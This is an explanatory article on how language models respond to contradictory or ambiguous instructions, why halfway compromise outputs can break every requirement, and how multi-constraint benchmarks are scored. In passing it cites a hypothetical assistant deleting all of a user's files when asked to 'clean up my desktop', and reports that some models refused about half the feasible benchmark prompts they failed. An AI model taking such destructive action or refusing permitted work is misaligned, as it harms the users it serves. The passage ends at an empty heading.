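# Ambiguous instructions and conflicting constraints in language models: why compromise outputs can violate several requirements at once

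## Requirements, conflicts and compromise outputs

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written instruction. An instruction usually sets several requirements, such as the text's length, tone, layout and some words that must appear in it. Sometimes these requirements contradict each other, and sometimes the wording leaves unclear what the person wants. The model usually produces text anyway, and the result may be a compromise that meets none of the requirements.

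*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of instructions with contradictions planted in them, includes a request for an email asking a software developer for a product demo. One of the request's two contradictions is about length, as the email must contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. A five-sentence email meets only the first requirement, and a ten-sentence email meets only the second. A compromise of six to nine sentences violates both, because it has more than five sentences but fewer than ten.

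### Requirements and how to check them

A requirement, which most papers call a constraint, is one condition that an instruction places on the output. Evaluators have to decide what counts as a single requirement. If an email's second sentence must include the keyword "demo" in lowercase, for example, an evaluator could count that as one requirement or two. This choice can affect the usual scores, which measure the share of requirements met.

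A requirement that an email have exactly five sentences has a yes-or-no test, once someone has settled whether the greeting counts as a sentence. A friendly tone, however, is a matter of degree. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores a requirement on exact formatting as either 0 or 1, but allows any value in between for a requirement on the level of detail. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) makes a similar distinction between hard constraints (length, keywords) and soft ones (method of reasoning, style, structure). This distinction is between surface form and meaning, so it doesn't quite match the first. For example, "Put the conclusion first" counts as a soft constraint but has something close to a yes-or-no test.

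A verifier is a program that uses fixed rules to check whether an output meets a requirement, for instance by counting sentences or searching for a word. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) uses verifiers that return both a pass or fail result and a graded score for closeness. For example, a 48-word text with a target of 50 words fails but scores about 0.96.

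A judge is a language model that reads a requirement and an output and decides whether the output meets it. Evaluators use judges for requirements such as tone, which no counting rule can check, but a judge can be wrong.

Some requirements need both a judge and a program to check them. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test of instructions about videos, uses a judge to extract the permitted word range from the instruction and then a program to count the words.

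### Four kinds of input

Requirements are contradictory when no output can meet all of them, which is different from being difficult to meet. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, uses a language model to filter out contradictory instructions with roughly this test. One of its contradictory examples requires text entirely in lowercase whose second paragraph begins with the capitalized word "Agreement".

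A contradiction can also involve three or more requirements when no two of them conflict. Suppose the email must have exactly five sentences, fewer than ten words in each sentence, and at least sixty words overall. An email can meet any two of these requirements but not all three, because five sentences of nine words come to only forty-five. Ren and colleagues' filter prompt allows a verdict of "conflict" only when at least one *pair* of requirements is mutually exclusive, so under a literal reading it would not flag this email. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by marking a minimal unsatisfiable core in each of their contradictory instructions. This is a set of requirements that no output can meet together, but that some output could meet if any one of them were removed.

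Conversations also produce borderline cases. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, describe a user who first forbids the model to mention names and then asks who sent an email. They count this as a direct contradiction between instructions. One could equally read the question as lifting the ban for that one email, which would leave no contradiction.

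Requirements are in tension when one output can meet them all, but only with difficulty. Ren and colleagues give the example of a two-paragraph book review of at most 100 words that covers three plot points with their effects, analyses two characters, and opens and closes with fixed phrases. They call such cases "feasibility challenges, not conflicts". The distinction matters because a failure on the book review is the writer's fault, whereas any answer to the contradictory email must break at least one requirement. The literature doesn't always make this distinction. Ren and colleagues' own list of constraint types includes "contradictory constraints", which covers demands that are "difficult or impossible" to satisfy at the same time.

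Vague words also make it harder to tell whether requirements conflict. A request for a "brief" email of 150 to 200 words may or may not contain a conflict, depending on what the user means by "brief". He et al. had their annotators rewrite pairs like this one. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly creates clear contradictions, such as "Respond in English" against "Respond in French", and skips any instruction too vague to have a clear opposite.

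In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) call a question ambiguous if it has distinct interpretations that lead to different answers. Their example is a request to a film database, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the two readings need different database queries. The requirement that the answers differ matters because two readings that lead to the same answer cause no trouble.

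An underspecified request omits information that the model needs to know which output the user wants. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes underspecified requests, where the problem is clear but facts needed to solve it are missing, from ambiguous ones, where it is unclear which problem the user is posing. The email request is underspecified because the model has to specify a preferred time frame for the demo, but the request doesn't include one. The request is also contradictory, so a single request can have more than one of the four kinds of problem.

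People leave out more than facts. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers' first queries to a search agent with their later versions, and sorted the missing information into scope (which period, place or population), exact technical terms, and preferences about the answer. A model can write a readable reply without knowing any of these. *LHAW* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a request is underspecified only if nobody could solve it without the missing information. The looser sense fits this subject better because the concern is replies that are readable but wrong for the user.

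Ambiguity is also easier to spot than missing information, because a reader can find the competing readings in the wording. Nothing in the wording shows that a fact is missing, so a model can fill the gap with a plausible value without anyone noticing.

The meaning of "underspecification" varies between papers. *LHAW* treats it as one of two types of ambiguity, while *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) uses it to cover ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of programming tasks.

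### Five responses, one of them a compromise

Faced with the email request, a model has roughly five options:

- ask which length the user wants, and write nothing yet;
- choose one length, write that email, and say that the other requirement had to go;
- choose one length and write that email without comment, which is a silent resolution;
- write two labelled emails, one of five sentences and one of ten;
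- blend the two lengths and write seven sentences.

Only the blend is a compromise output, meaning one that falls between competing requirements or readings instead of meeting one of them. The other four either delay the writing or deliver at least one email that fully meets one of the two length requirements.

Published lists of responses to ambiguous or contradictory instructions tend to omit blended replies. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) let an assistant respond to an ambiguous question by guessing one reading, answering several readings, or asking for clarification. Their example is "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could refer to the men's team or the women's. A blended reply would give a single figure between the two totals, which would be wrong for both teams. He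 and colleagues sort replies to contradictory instructions mainly by whether the reply acknowledges the contradiction. A five-sentence email and a seven-sentence email that both fail to mention it therefore fall into the same class, although the first meets one of the length requirements and the second meets neither.

Failing to mention a conflict between instructions and blending those instructions are faults that can occur separately. A model could attach a note to the seven-sentence email explaining that it aimed for the middle. The note would be honest and useful, but the email would still violate both length instructions.

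It is harder to distinguish blending readings from answering each one separately. Saparina and Lapata contrast labelled answers, one for each reading, with a long-form answer that combines the readings. One of their examples is a passage on the history of Silesia followed by the question "What other state ruled it?" The long-form answer names Greater Moravia, the Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire in one sentence. The reader has to pick out the relevant state, but the sentence contains the right answer to every reading, so it isn't a compromise output in the sense used here. They give no long-form version for the film request, where a database query either applies the budget limit to the horror films or doesn't.

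With actions the blend can look absurd. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that responds by deleting all the files. The document recommends thinking about which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and asking clarifying questions as appropriate. Suppose that the assistant instead split the difference between tidying and deleting, and deleted half the files. Someone who wanted a tidy screen has lost half their work, and someone who wanted an empty one still has files on it. Tang and colleagues have a more sober case of the same shape: a city council can fund a hospital upgrade or a river restoration, and if it splits the budget, neither project gets enough. (They build that outcome into the scenario, so it illustrates the problem and isn't evidence of how often splitting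 fails.)

### Two ways to count success

Suppose an evaluation collects $N$ outputs, and output $i$ answers an instruction with $k_i$ requirements. Let $s_{ij}=1$ if output $i$ meets its $j$-th requirement and $s_{ij}=0$ if it doesn't. The per-requirement rate takes the share of requirements that each output meets and averages those shares over the outputs:

$$\text{per-requirement rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i}s_{ij}$$

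The all-pass rate is the share of outputs that meet every requirement:

$$\text{all-pass rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k_i}s_{ij}$$

The product equals 1 only if every $s_{ij}$ in it equals 1, so a single miss sends the whole output to zero.

The three imaginary emails below illustrate both. For these examples, we drop the ten-sentence requirement so that the email is possible to write. This leaves four requirements: exactly five sentences, the opening phrase "I hope this message finds you well", the word "demo" in lowercase, and a Chinese idiom somewhere in the text.

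| Email | Five sentences | Opening phrase | "demo" | Idiom | Share met | All met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/4 | 0 |

The per-requirement rate is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3, or 75%. The all-pass rate is 1/3, about 33%. The all-pass rate can never exceed the per-requirement rate, and the two are equal when each instruction has only one requirement.

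*MDP-GRPO* (2026) uses the formulas above and calls the results the soft and hard success rates. Vasileva calls them marginal and strict CSR (constraint satisfaction rate), and Xu and colleagues call them constraint pass rate and instruction pass rate. However, Xu and colleagues, like He and colleagues, pool the requirements from all outputs and take the share met, which gives instructions with more requirements more weight. If one email meets both of its requirements and another meets four of its eight, averaging by output gives 75% and pooling gives 6/10, or 60%. The two methods agree when every instruction has the same number of requirements, as in the table.

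If we restore the ten-sentence requirement in place of the idiom, no email can meet all four requirements. Three emails of five, seven and ten sentences, all with the right opening phrase and a lowercase "demo", meet three, two and three of them. The per-requirement rate is 8/12, about 67%, and the all-pass rate is 0, as it would be for any model. Replacing the seven-sentence email with a five-sentence one that gets the opening phrase wrong leaves both rates unchanged, because that email also meets two requirements, even though none of the three emails now breaks both length requirements. Neither rate distinguishes a compromise output from an ordinary slip, so contradictory instructions need their own scoring rule.

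## Why a halfway answer can miss every requirement

We can treat each length requirement as the set of emails that meet it. Let $F$ be the set of emails with exactly five sentences and $T$ the set of emails with at least ten. No email belongs to both, so $F\cap T=\varnothing$. Emails with six to nine sentences belong to neither set, so a seven-sentence email breaks both requirements.

Some contradictions have no gap of this kind. "Fewer than ten sentences" and "at least ten sentences" exclude each other, but every email meets one of them, so no email can miss both. The neither rate is the share of outputs that meet neither of two contradictory requirements. Instructions without a gap can only lower this rate, however badly a model handles them.

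Many requirements, unlike sentence counts, have no natural order. No language lies between English and French the way seven lies between five and ten, but a reply that switches between them from paragraph to paragraph still violates both an instruction to write in English and an instruction to write in French. A compromise can therefore fail both requirements whenever some outputs satisfy neither, even if the requirements don't fall on a scale.

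### Adding up the errors

When no possible email meets every requirement, someone who still has to send one needs a way to rank the imperfect options. *Constraint hierarchies* (Borning, Freeman-Benson and Wilson, 1992) develops a theory for such problems. It separates constraints that must hold from preferences that should hold if possible, and presents several ways to choose among solutions that satisfy different preferences. Jampel's 1996 thesis builds on this theory and describes the choice as measuring the error against each requirement, then combining the errors into a total.

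The simplest way to measure error is to score an output 0 if it meets the requirement and 1 if it doesn't. The alternative is to measure how far off the output is, which Jampel defines as its distance from the nearest value that would meet the requirement. If a number must be at least 3 and it is 1, the error is 2, because the nearest acceptable value is 3.

For an email of $n$ sentences, the distance from "exactly five" is $|n-5|$ and the distance from "at least ten" is $\max(0,\,10-n)$. The table shows three ways of combining these distances.

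| Sentences | Distance from "exactly five" | Distance from "at least ten" | Requirements violated | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 11 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 36 |

Counting violations gives the same answer as the set argument. An email of five sentences, or of ten or more, violates one requirement, and an email of any other length violates two. But counting has its own flaw, because it rates an email of forty sentences the same as one of ten, even though forty is much further from the five that the user also asked for.

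Adding the distances fixes that, but the total doesn't show how many requirements an email breaks. Between five and ten sentences, each extra sentence moves the email one further from one requirement and one closer to the other, so the total stays at 5. A seven-sentence email that breaks both requirements gets the same total as a five-sentence email that breaks one.

With squared distances, the ranking reverses. The emails of seven and eight sentences have the lowest total, 13, while the emails of five and ten sentences, which each meet one requirement, have 25. Anyone who minimised this total would choose an email that violates both requirements. Jampel also lists a worst-case rule, which minimises the largest single error. It gives the same two emails, because their largest error is 3, compared with 5 for the emails of five and ten sentences.

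The University of Washington's *Soft Constraints Assignment* (2017), a set of exercises with solutions, contains nearly the same problem. Two numbers should each be zero if possible, but stronger constraints force them to add up to 4. If all that matters is whether each preference holds exactly, there are two best answers: 0 and 4, or 4 and 0. Adding the errors makes every split between those two equally good. Squaring them leaves a single answer, 2 and 2, in which neither number is zero. (The sheet gives the total for this answer as 4, a slip for 8, but it is still lower than the 10 for a split of 1 and 3.)

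### Convex and concave penalties

The general pattern depends on how the penalty for an error grows with its size. Suppose two requirements are a distance $D$ apart, and an output between them is at distance $d$ from one and $D-d$ from the other. Let $\varphi(d)$ be the penalty for missing a requirement by $d$, with $\varphi(0)=0$. An output that fully meets one requirement misses the other by $D$, so its total penalty is $\varphi(D)$.

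A penalty is concave if each further step away costs no more than the step before it. For any concave penalty,

$$\varphi(d)+\varphi(D-d)\;\ge\;\frac{d}{D}\,\varphi(D)+\frac{D-d}{D}\,\varphi(D)=\varphi(D),$$

so no output in the gap can beat the ends. The square root is an example. Its total is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ for an email of five or ten sentences and $\sqrt2+\sqrt3\approx3.15$ for one of seven. Counting violations is the extreme case, with the whole cost falling on the first step away from the requirement.

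A penalty is convex if each further step adds at least as much as the one before. The inequality then reverses. If each step adds strictly more than the last, as with a squared penalty, the total is lowest in the middle, because two small misses add up to a smaller penalty than one large one. A penalty proportional to distance is both convex and concave, so the total in the table didn't change.

Giving one requirement more weight avoids the middle when penalties are proportional, since any difference in weight makes one end of the gap the best choice. With squared penalties, the difference must be large. If "exactly five" counts three times as much as "at least ten", a five-sentence email has a total penalty of 25, but a six-sentence email has 3 + 16 = 19 and wins, even though it breaks both requirements. The five-sentence email has the lower total only when the weight on "exactly five" is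 more than nine times the other.

An example from Jampel shows how odd a compromise can be, although he uses it to make a different point. Ninety-nine people want a meeting at 2 p.m. and one wants it at 3 p.m. Minimising the squared differences would put the meeting at 36 seconds past two, a time nobody asked for.

### When halfway is the right answer

Nobody would complain about those 36 seconds. People who ask for a meeting at 2 p.m. accept a range of times around it, and people who ask for five sentences may accept a range too.

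If the acceptable ranges overlap, an output in the overlap meets both requirements, so they don't really contradict each other. Suppose the user would accept up to $a$ sentences more than five, and up to $b$ sentences fewer than ten. The ranges meet if $5+a\ge10-b$, that is, if $a+b\ge5$, so a compromise works only when the two tolerances together are large enough to close the gap. A user who would tolerate two sentences over and three under would accept seven. With a tolerance of one sentence each way, one requirement allows five or six sentences and the other allows nine or more, so the seven-sentence email still fails both.

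Compromise can also be right when people value getting close to what they asked for. Jampel notes that, formally, an assignment that "partially satisfies" a constraint doesn't satisfy it. This reading suits a form that rejects any text over its character limit, but it poorly describes a request for an email that is both detailed and quick to read, where a medium-length email gives the user some of each.

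Even then, the right choice depends on how the penalty grows with the error. If two managers must sign the same email, one may ask for five sentences and the other for ten. If each would accept a difference of two or three sentences but refuse to sign over a difference of five, squared penalties describe their interests quite well, and a seven-sentence email is the sensible choice. If each objects as soon as the length is wrong, and only slightly more as the error grows, the seven-sentence email annoys both of them and satisfying one would be better. An evaluator can't tell which penalty applies from the numbers in the instruction alone. Words such as "exactly" and "at least" suggest, but don't prove, that the user meant a sharp limit.

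### Weakening a problem that has no solution

Researchers in constraint satisfaction, the field that studies how to find values that meet a set of conditions, call a problem over-constrained when nothing can meet all of its conditions. Jampel writes that such problems can arise when someone makes a mistake, combines two specifications that each made sense alone, or writes down preferences in a language that can't mark them as less important than the other conditions.

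He illustrates the last with a story from a colleague who had worked on an airline's timetable. The modellers found that the airline's conditions had no solution, checked their work repeatedly, and finally told the client, who already knew. The airline's staff were used to relaxing certain constraints, but nobody had written down which ones. Someone who asks for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten may likewise know which number matters.

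Freuder and Wallace (1992), in *Partial constraint satisfaction*, proposed solving such problems partially, in particular by satisfying as many constraints as possible. They also proposed a more general model, which Barták (1998) explains in *Guide to Constraint Programming*. In this model, one finds an easier problem close to the original and solves it completely, rather than looking for an output that comes close to solving the original. Every solution to the original also solves this weaker problem, which may have others. One can weaken a problem by allowing new values for a variable, allowing new combinations of values in a constraint, or removing a variable or a constraint. Freuder showed that all of these amount to allowing new combinations.

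The standard example is a robot that has to choose matching clothes. It has a red and a white shirt, cordovans (leather shoes) and sneakers, and blue, denim and grey trousers. The only shirt and shoes that match are the white shirt and the cordovans. But cordovans go only with grey trousers, and grey trousers only with the red shirt, so no outfit works. Barták measures the distance to a weaker problem by counting the extra pairs one has to allow. Five outfits need only one extra pair each, so each breaks one rule and keeps the other two. For instance, if the robot may wear the white shirt with sneakers, it can add the denim trousers without breaking another rule.

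The same measure works for the email, with sentence counts in place of pairs. Accepting a ten-sentence email takes one change, adding 10 to the counts that "exactly five" allows. Accepting a seven-sentence email takes two, because 7 must be added to the counts that each requirement allows. The compromise therefore solves a problem further from the one the user posed.

That result depends on which changes are allowed. A requirement for "five or ten sentences" is rather artificial, so one might allow only changes that widen a range without leaving gaps. To admit ten sentences, "exactly five" then becomes "five to ten", which adds five values. To admit seven, "exactly five" becomes "five to seven" and "at least ten" becomes "at least seven", which add two and three values. The two emails therefore tie, as they did under the proportional penalties. Barták's other distance counts how many *solutions*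 the weaker problem gains. It can't separate the emails under the single-value changes either, since exactly one length becomes acceptable in each case. An evaluator who uses the general model to find the nearest solvable problem still has to choose how to measure distance.

### Which requirements one output can meet together

With more than two requirements, it helps to know which combinations are possible. Liffiton and Sakallah, in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, use three definitions:

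- A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is the same thing as Xu and colleagues' minimal unsatisfiable core, a conflict that disappears if one removes any member.
- A *maximal satisfiable subset* is a group that one output can meet together, and that becomes impossible if one adds any of the remaining requirements.
- A *minimal correction subset* is what one has to drop to arrive at a maximal satisfiable subset.

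An email might have five requirements: exactly five sentences (*five*), at least ten sentences (*ten*), fewer than ten words in each sentence (*short*), at least sixty words overall (*sixty*), and the word "demo" in lowercase (*demo*).

The two minimal unsatisfiable subsets are {*five*, *ten*} and {*five*, *short*, *sixty*}, the three-way conflict described earlier. {*ten*, *short*, *sixty*} can be satisfied together, since ten sentences of eight words make eighty words. *Demo* conflicts with nothing.

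Removing at least one member of every unsatisfiable group, and no more than necessary, leaves a maximal satisfiable subset. Dropping *five* resolves both conflicts, while keeping it requires dropping *ten* and either *short* or *sixty*.

| Requirements kept | Requirements dropped | An email that meets them |
|---|---|---|
| *ten*, *short*, *sixty*, *demo* | *five* | ten sentences of eight words |
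| *five*, *short*, *demo* | *ten*, *sixty* | five sentences of nine words |
| *five*, *sixty*, *demo* | *ten*, *short* | five sentences of twelve words |

Liffiton and Sakallah build their algorithm on this relation between conflicts and corrections. It first finds the correction subsets, which is easier because ordinary solvers are good at finding constraints that can hold together, and then derives the conflicts from them. They want all the conflicts because a single one may only partly explain why the constraints can't all be met. If a model reported only the clash between five and ten sentences in the email example, the user might withdraw the ten-sentence requirement, and the email would still be impossible because of the word counts.

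The attainable maximum is the largest number of an instruction's requirements that one output can meet. Here it is four out of five. The largest satisfiable subset is always maximal, but a maximal subset can be smaller, as the two groups of three in the table show. The running example in Liffiton and Sakallah's paper has six logical conditions. One of its maximal subsets contains five conditions, and the other four subsets contain three each.

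A seven-sentence email can also meet three of the five requirements, as many as each of the five-sentence emails. With nine words per sentence, it has sixty-three words and can satisfy *short*, *sixty* and *demo*. It isn't in the table because adding more sentences could satisfy *ten* as well without breaking those three. The five-sentence emails can't meet another requirement without breaking one they already meet. Maximality therefore distinguishes the compromise from an honest choice even when both meet the same number of requirements.

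It doesn't always do so. Suppose the company also has a template that allows at most eight sentences. The seven-sentence email then meets *short*, *sixty*, *demo* and the template, and four out of six is now the most that any email can meet. A halfway answer can meet as many requirements as any other when some other requirement happens to fall inside the gap.

### Why meeting the most requirements may not serve the user

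Given the table above, a program that maximises the number of requirements met would write the ten-sentence email, which the user may or may not want.

Jampel defends counting with his example of the meeting. Some methods rank one solution above another only if it satisfies everything the other does and more. Under those methods, 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. are equally acceptable, because neither time satisfies the other group. He calls that result "ridiculous" when ninety-nine people want one time and a single person of equal rank wants the other. His judgment is hard to dispute when each wish is separate and matters equally, but the requirements in an instruction are often neither separate nor equally important. Their number depends on how the evaluator divides them up, and Jampel notes in passing that a program which removes duplicates would treat the ninety-nine identical wishes as one.

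More seriously, one requirement can depend on another for its purpose. Suppose the user wanted short sentences because five of them would fit on a phone's screen. An email of ten short sentences doesn't fit, so keeping them short achieves little. That email still gets credit for *short*, so the four requirements it meets include one that no longer serves its purpose. The user might much prefer the email of five short sentences, even though it meets only three.

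In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a benchmark that gives models growing lists of instructions, GPT-5-mini was given eight instructions and followed the one to output JSON (a data format that programs read). Doing so broke four others, so the reply met at most four of the eight. If the other seven were compatible with each other, a reply in ordinary prose could have met all seven. But if a program was expecting JSON, it couldn't have read that reply, and meeting the other seven would have been useless.

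A solution can also meet a requirement trivially. In one of Barták's weakened versions of the clothes problem, the robot wears no shoes, so no rule about shoes can fail. Likewise, a blank email meets *short* because it contains no sentence of ten words or more. A method that only counts met requirements doesn't distinguish these cases from real successes.

An early program called DOC dealt with some of this by leaving the final judgement to the user. It relaxed the least important constraints, and if the user rejected the result, it moved on to the next-best set until the user accepted one (*Diagnosing and solving over-determined constraint satisfaction problems*, 1993). In a test on the Dutch football league's 1992–1993 schedule, it reduced the number and importance of violated constraints by 56%. This method requires someone to rank the constraints by importance. With such a ranking, a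 higher requirement can override a lower one, as Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and colleagues assume for conflicting traffic rules in *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms* (2024). The email request has no ranking, so the maximal subsets give the user a list of sensible options without picking one.

### Objectives and models

These calculations rank outputs by objectives someone might choose. They don't show that a language model computes a penalty, squared or otherwise. A model that writes seven sentences behaves *as if* it were minimising squared distances, but a miscounted attempt at ten could produce the same email.

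Models given conflicting instructions can also land away from the midpoint. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas, with no rule about which should take priority. The models frequently favoured one persona, and even replies that looked like compromises could lean towards one side. Equal squared penalties would put the reply in the middle. A lean could come from unequal weights, or from a model settling on one persona and then softening its wording. A language model labelled the replies, and the paper acknowledges that this judge may bring its own assumptions to subtle compromises.

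Changing the gap between the two requirements would be one way to tell such explanations apart. If the user asked for exactly five sentences and also at least twenty, a model minimizing the sum of equally weighted squared penalties would write twelve or thirteen. A model that aimed for twenty but miscounted should usually end up much closer to twenty.

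## How failures accumulate when requirements are compatible

The more requirements an instruction contains, the more chances a model has to miss one, even if a single output could meet them all. To judge how many failures a contradiction adds, an evaluator first has to know how often models fail when the requirements are compatible.

Vasileva measures this with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prompt is an instruction to write a short text on some topic that meets one to twelve requirements. A program draws the requirements at random from 36 types after filtering out impossible combinations. In one prompt with four requirements, the model must write an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Vasileva ran 15 models on more than 4,000 prompts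 and checked every requirement with rule-based verifiers.

With a single requirement, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time. With eight, they met 40.7% of the individual requirements, but only 5.7% of their outputs met all eight. With twelve, the per-requirement rate was 29.2% and the all-pass rate 1.4%. Vasileva fitted a curve to the results for up to eight requirements, where $k$ is the number of requirements:

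$$\text{per-requirement rate}(k)\approx 72.0\%\times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added requirement lowers the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. The curve predicted the results for nine to twelve requirements to within 0.2 percentage points on average. The all-pass rate falls much faster, roughly as $e^{-0.376k}$ for $k$ requirements, so each added requirement removes about 31% of the remaining successes.

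Models vary widely around these averages. The last column below gives the smallest number of requirements at which a model's all-pass rate drops below 50%.

| Model | Per-requirement rate, 1 requirement | 8 requirements | 12 requirements | All-pass rate under 50% from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
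| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models fall under 50% at three requirements or fewer. The fitted factor for each added requirement ranges from 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.977 for Claude 4.7 Opus, but not all of that spread reflects skill at following instructions. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), while Claude 4.7 Opus had four times as many. With the smaller limit, it ranked tenth instead of second. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked off its final answer as the prompt asked in only 47% of cases, so the verifiers often checked its reasoning as well.

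When an exact sentence count was the only requirement, the models met it practically every time, but across all prompts they met it only 54% of the time. A seven-sentence reply to the contradictory email request may therefore be an ordinary miscount.

### Why multiplying the average goes wrong

Vasileva argues that failures are nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every requirement is roughly the product of the individual chances. The simplest estimate uses the average rate for every requirement. With eight requirements, that gives $0.41^8$, or about 0.08%. The observed rate is 5.7%, about seventy times higher.

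Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging the models' rates before raising them to the eighth power, which understates how often outputs meet all eight requirements. Suppose one model meets each requirement 80% of the time and another never meets any. Their average rate is 40%, and $0.4^8$ is about 0.07%. But the first model meets all eight requirements in 16.8% of its outputs, so the average all-pass rate across the two models is 8.4%.

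Vasileva's models are unequal in this way. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5% instead of 0.08%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of the 1.5%. This is still well below 5.7%.

Prompts are unequal too. Avoiding one forbidden word is easy, whereas hitting an exact character count is nearly impossible for most models. Vasileva sorted the prompts into thirds by difficulty and found that, with one requirement, models succeeded on 94% of the easiest third and 44% of the hardest. A model can therefore do well on a prompt with eight easy requirements even though its average rate suggests that it would almost never meet eight at once. (Differences *within* a prompt work the other way. Two requirements with rates of 90% and 10% average 50%, but their product is 9%, not 25%.)

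We can also check the product for one model at a time, to remove the differences between models. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of individual requirements when given six, and $0.858^6$ is about 40%. Its actual all-pass rate was at least 50%, because it first fell below 50% at seven requirements. For Claude 4.7 Opus with five requirements, the product is 33%, and the actual rate was also at least 50%.

Vasileva uses a finer prediction, which multiplies the pass rates of the requirements in each prompt. The observed all-pass rate exceeds this prediction by 26 points with one requirement, about 4 points with eight and 1 point with twelve. She calls this surplus a base-rate artifact, and that must be right for prompts with one requirement, because a single requirement has nothing to combine with. Her prediction for those prompts is about 44%, close to the average over prompts of all lengths, although models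 met single requirements 70.7% of the time.

She also concludes that the results approach independence as the number of requirements grows, but this is true only in percentage points, because the observed and predicted success rates both approach zero. With twelve requirements, the models succeeded 1.4% of the time, which was 1.0 percentage point above the prediction, so the predicted rate was 0.4%. They still succeeded more than three times as often as predicted, much as they did with eight requirements.

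### One wrong count, several failures

Some requirements fail together because they depend on the same feature of the output. Suppose an email must have exactly five sentences, and their first letters must spell "DREAM". If the model writes a sixth sentence, it breaks both requirements with one mistake. The email could still meet a limit on words per sentence, because that limit doesn't depend on the number of sentences.

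Vasileva measures this coupling with the coefficient $\varphi$, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no results. It is zero when failures are independent and positive when two requirements tend to fail in the same outputs. Across 601 pairs, the mean is 0.067, and more than half are within 0.05 of zero. The most strongly correlated pairs share an output feature. The coefficient is 0.517 for two requirements about document format, 0.501 for sentence count and an acrostic like the one above, and 0.490 for two requirements about the numbers in the text. The mean absolute value of $\varphi$ is 0.113 for pairs that share an output feature and 0.058 for other pairs.

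Coupling makes a bad output worse, but for given individual rates it *raises* the all-pass rate, because the failures pile up in fewer outputs. If a model meets each of two requirements with probability $p$, it meets both with probability

$$p^2+\varphi\,p(1-p).$$

With $p=0.5$, the probability of joint success is 25% when failures are independent and 37.5% when $\varphi=0.5$. Vasileva searches the negative coefficients for pairs of requirements that are easier to satisfy together, finds only one below −0.05, and concludes that no choice of requirements would avoid the collapse. But the formula shows that a negative coefficient makes joint success less likely, so this search can't support her conclusion.

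Eight requirements make 28 pairs, so even weak correlations add up. In the third row below, each model's rate varies from output to output, following a beta distribution, just enough to give every pair a correlation of 0.067.

| Assumption | All-pass rate with eight requirements |
|---|---|
| One average rate for all models, independent failures | 0.08% |
| Each model's own rate, independent failures | 1.5% |
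| Each model's own rate, every pair correlated at 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Some of what remains probably comes from differences between prompts, and some from outputs that miss nearly every requirement at once, such as refusals. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the feasible prompts they failed. Vasileva takes the median correlation across models, so patterns found in only a few models have little effect on the result. "Nearly independent" describes a typical pair of requirements well, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether a model will meet eight requirements together.

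Independence also doesn't explain why each requirement becomes harder to meet in a longer list. If GPT-5.5 had kept its single-requirement pass rate of 98.4%, independent failures would have given it an all-pass rate of 88% with eight requirements. At its actual per-requirement rate of 80.2%, they would give 17%. Most of the predicted drop for this model therefore comes from the lower pass rate on each requirement, and only a small part from multiplying. Vasileva checked and found that longer lists didn't contain harder types of requirement. Structural requirements, such as sentence and paragraph counts, lost about twice as much of their initial pass rate per added requirement as lexical ones did. Her correlations can't reveal this general effect because she computes them among prompts with the same number of requirements. They are evidence against particular pairs interfering with each other,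 but a long list can still make every requirement in it harder to meet.

The amount of coupling also depends on the task. An earlier abstract by Vasileva, with 30 requirement types and 14 models, reports a mean $\varphi$ of only 0.017 and a performance floor of about 16%. With 36 types and 15 models, the correlation is higher and the average curve no longer has a floor. In the abstract's visual task, where models select from computer-generated scenes under several requirements, $\varphi$ is 0.89. A single factor, how accurately the model perceives the scene, explains nearly all of the shared failure.

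### Planning, correcting and retrying

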